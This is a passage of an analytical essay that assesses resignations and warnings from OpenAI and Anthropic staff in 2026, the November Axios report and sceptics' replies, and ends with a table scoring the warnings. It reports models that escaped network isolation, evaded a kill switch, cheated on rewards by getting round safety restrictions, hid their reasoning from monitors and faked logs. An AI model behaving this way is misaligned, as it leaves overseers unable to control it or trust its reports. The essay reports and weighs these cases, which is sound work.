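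She thought the first advertisements would probably follow the rules, so OpenAI's good behaviour in the first months would not refute her. Ten months is too short a time to judge her prediction, but outsiders could test it over several years by asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without advertisements and checking whether the answers start to favour advertisers.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had attracted.

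Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, nearly all of it at OpenAI, though some headlines implied he had spent all three at Anthropic. Mint reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Coxon gave a matching account to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, saying he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He therefore knew much less about Anthropic's culture than about OpenAI's.

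Because he left before his shares vested, he also no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's value rose. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he criticised it more harshly than Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt trapped in a race.

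Coxon's posts contained very little about misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors but feared it would under pressure. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

His main factual claim was that his colleagues sincerely feared AI could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. Staff who still worked at the companies soon backed up the first part. Among them was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions and puts the risk above 10% over the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger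 admitting that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% unless governments or companies intervened, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

These replies do not show how many people share the fear, because they come from a few named employees at two companies with thousands of staff. Coxon also thought that many at OpenAI did not see the danger. An anonymous survey of all staff would give a much better estimate.

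### What insiders believe and what is true

Even if every employee at both companies feared extinction, that would not show that extinction is likely. Their fear would be some evidence, because they see models before anyone else and understand them better than most people. But much of the fear rests on arguments about systems nobody has built yet, and working at an AI company gives only a limited advantage in judging those arguments.

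Colleagues' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems if they all formed their views in the same way, because their conclusions are not independent. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that outgrows human control, while he was at school. People who already fear this may choose to work at a company known for safety, and once there they read the same papers and talk to one another.

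An insider's view is more informative if it changed because of something he saw at work. Coxon told Time that he left because he had concluded that progress was accelerating and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He cited the Hugging Face attack among his reasons. Outsiders can examine the published reports on that attack themselves.

Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026) reports that he told Fox News in September that AI could start making itself smarter as early as 2027, and that some people spoke of six months. He added that the risk of current models taking control was still minimal. Outsiders will need to agree on what counts as self-improvement before they can judge the forecast, because companies already use AI to help write the code for new models.

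Forecasts of extinction are especially hard to score. Suppose an outsider thinks that two estimates of the risk over the next decade, Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 1%, are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the outsider should compare how probable that outcome was under each estimate:

*0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 48%*

After ten safe years, the outsider would still give Hubinger's figure a 48% chance of being right, because survival was likely on both views. Those years would count for more against Williams's 70%. In the same comparison with the sceptic, the chance that his figure was right would fall from 50% to 23%. But this would be a fair test only if nobody intervened, which his estimate assumed. If his warning led people to prevent a disaster, the safe years could make his estimate look wrong.

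### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the framework the company uses to decide whether a model is too risky to release. This work put him in a good position to compare what OpenAI knew about its models with what it published.

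A former OpenAI safety employee argued that releasing systems and fixing faults afterward makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow more serious as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning. He cited as evidence the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

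Robinson also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could easily check this claim and refute it by naming a few such people. Instead, Joshua Achiam, who still works at the company, wrote that Robinson's central criticism, that professional safety engineering had not taken root in AI, was "substantial and correct". He described Robinson as sober and thoughtful and said he had not arrived with fixed opinions about extinction. So Robinson's concerns are less likely than Coxon's to reflect views he held before he joined.

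Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. The firm helps explain why his essay received so much attention, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI employs experts from aviation.

OpenAI replied that it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. There is evidence for this. A few days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in internal safety tests. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 November that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got past its network isolation.

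The same dates also support Robinson, who described a pattern in which failures come first and repairs follow. OpenAI paused because a safeguard had already failed, and it now requires its most advanced models to be trained in environments isolated from the internet. This does not prove that the whole culture is broken, because a company with a good safety culture also learns from accidents. But a nuclear plant is expected to test its containment before needing it, and by that standard his criticism is fair.

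### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they described tests in which the models had become difficult or, at times, impossible to control.

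Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes the sources' two main concerns. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can teach a capable model to cheat, including by getting around safety restrictions for a higher score. The second is that some models conceal their reasoning, or write explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them but do not match what the models did.

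Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use or making them available only for certain kinds of work. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Neither company denied the main points in its published reply. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen its security. These replies make it more likely that the debate inside the companies is real, but neither company confirmed any specific test result.

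Named sources independently support part of the Axios report. In September, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. That matches what Axios's sources described, although it concerns only one model at one company.

Unnamed sources have good reason to hide their identities, given what has happened to other employees who raised concerns. Axios's reporters presumably know who they are and could check where they work, but readers can't tell how many of the two dozen ran the tests and how many only heard about them. Several may have been repeating the same result from the same meeting. Readers also can't tell who has a grudge or wants a rival team's project to lose its funding.

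Two dozen sources is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reporter who asks about safety fears will mostly hear from people who have them, and two dozen is a small share of the staff at these companies. That is enough to show that serious disagreement exists, but not what most employees think. Inc. Russia points out that nobody outside the companies can independently assess the scale of the danger while the models remain unreleased.

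Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Their testimony would help most if Congress asked what they had seen themselves and then asked the companies for the test records.

### The sceptics

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI models, is the most prominent critic of the warnings. He called safety fears a "distraction" in response to Amodei's proposal to slow down AI development. Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. He has called such predictions "completely false" and condemned talk of armageddon as irresponsible.

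Huang would lose a lot of business if AI companies slowed down, but that does not make him wrong. He also said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that anyone whose agents caused damage would face heavy civil and criminal liability. On this view, the threat of punishment already gives developers enough reason to be careful. That threat works better for damage a company can pay for than for a catastrophe it could not survive or repair.

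The record so far gives sceptics some support. No AI system has caused anything close to the disasters insiders fear, and the break-ins of 2026 did limited damage. Sceptics can reasonably say that the warnings assume many unproven steps between agents that cheat on tests and machines that kill everyone. Insiders answer that a developer should learn to control weak systems before it builds strong ones. Both points can be right, since failing to contain agents is a real problem whether or not it leads to extinction.

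Other critics attack the people giving the warnings. Some supporters of rapid AI development see Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to obtain regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his message, and some of their organisations receive money from funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. This shows that he had organised help with publicity, but not that anyone else planned his resignation. A plot would also not explain why serving employees agreed with him.

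A related suspicion is that warnings are a form of marketing, since AI powerful enough to end the world would seem valuable. That could explain warnings from executives, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that Anthropic listed existential risk to humanity in the prospectus for its share sale. This is weak evidence of either marketing or sincere fear, because companies list risks largely to keep investors from later claiming they weren't warned.

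### Warnings that nobody remembers

People remember the warnings that proved correct, which makes insiders look more reliable than they are. Accounts of 2024 still include Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft because the company confirmed it. If the records had shown that the board approved the tests, few people would mention the claim today.

The harm that OpenAI's own researchers feared from GPT-2, an early language model, did not appear on any large scale. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, and OpenAI had admitted that it was unsure.

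Lists of departures have the same weakness. El Observador counted Coxon as the twelfth insider to leave with a public warning, starting with Anthropic's founders. It set apart people who gave no safety reason, such as OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Many more employees left without a public statement, and nobody knows how many of them were worried. Selection can also exclude accurate warnings, because confidentiality agreements can keep them from reaching the public.

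A fairer record would list every public warning when it is made, rather than after events prove it right. Each entry would include the date and what would count against the warning, and someone would review the whole list a few years later. Until such a list exists, the verdicts below describe a few famous warnings and do not give a success rate for insiders in general.

| Warning | Type | Verdict by December 2026 | Reason |
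|---|---|---|---|
| Leike: his team struggled for computing power | Conduct | Borne out | Saunders and Fortune's sources support it |
| Leike: OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Culture | Partly borne out | OpenAI resumed a test after an incomplete repair, but Schulman disagreed and the worst incident did not involve a product |
| Kokotajlo: Microsoft tested a model without the safety board's approval | Conduct | Borne out | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed the main facts |
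| Kokotajlo: OpenAI would not behave responsibly around AGI | Forecast | Unresolved | The situation he described has not clearly arrived |
| Saunders: hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models | Conduct | Partly borne out | Aschenbrenner also complained of weak security, but no published record confirms the number |
| Saunders: AI systems would learn to hide misbehaviour | Forecast | Borne out | Agents faked parts of their logs in 2026 |
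| Saunders: AGI could plausibly exist within three years | Forecast | Unresolved | The three years end in September 2027 |
| Brundage: no leading developer was ready for AGI | Culture | Borne out | Developers failed to contain weaker systems two years later |
| Sharma: pressure made it hard to act on the company's values | Culture | Unresolved | He described no event that anyone could check |
| Hitzig: OpenAI would come to break its promises on advertising | Forecast | Unresolved | She expected the change to come after the first advertisements |
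| Coxon: people building AI fear that it could kill everyone | Claim about colleagues' beliefs | Borne out for some staff | Named employees of both companies confirmed it, but nobody has measured how many agree |
| Coxon: AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Forecast | Unresolved | Colleagues share the fear, but that does not show it is justified |
| Robinson: OpenAI's culture makes repeated failures inevitable | Culture | Partly borne out | OpenAI tightened its controls after failures, but it also held back a model before release |
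| Axios's sources: unreleased models hide their reasoning | Conduct | Partly borne out | OpenAI reported deception in one model; outsiders can't test the others |
| OpenAI's researchers in 2019: people would misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | Forecast | Not borne out | OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model |
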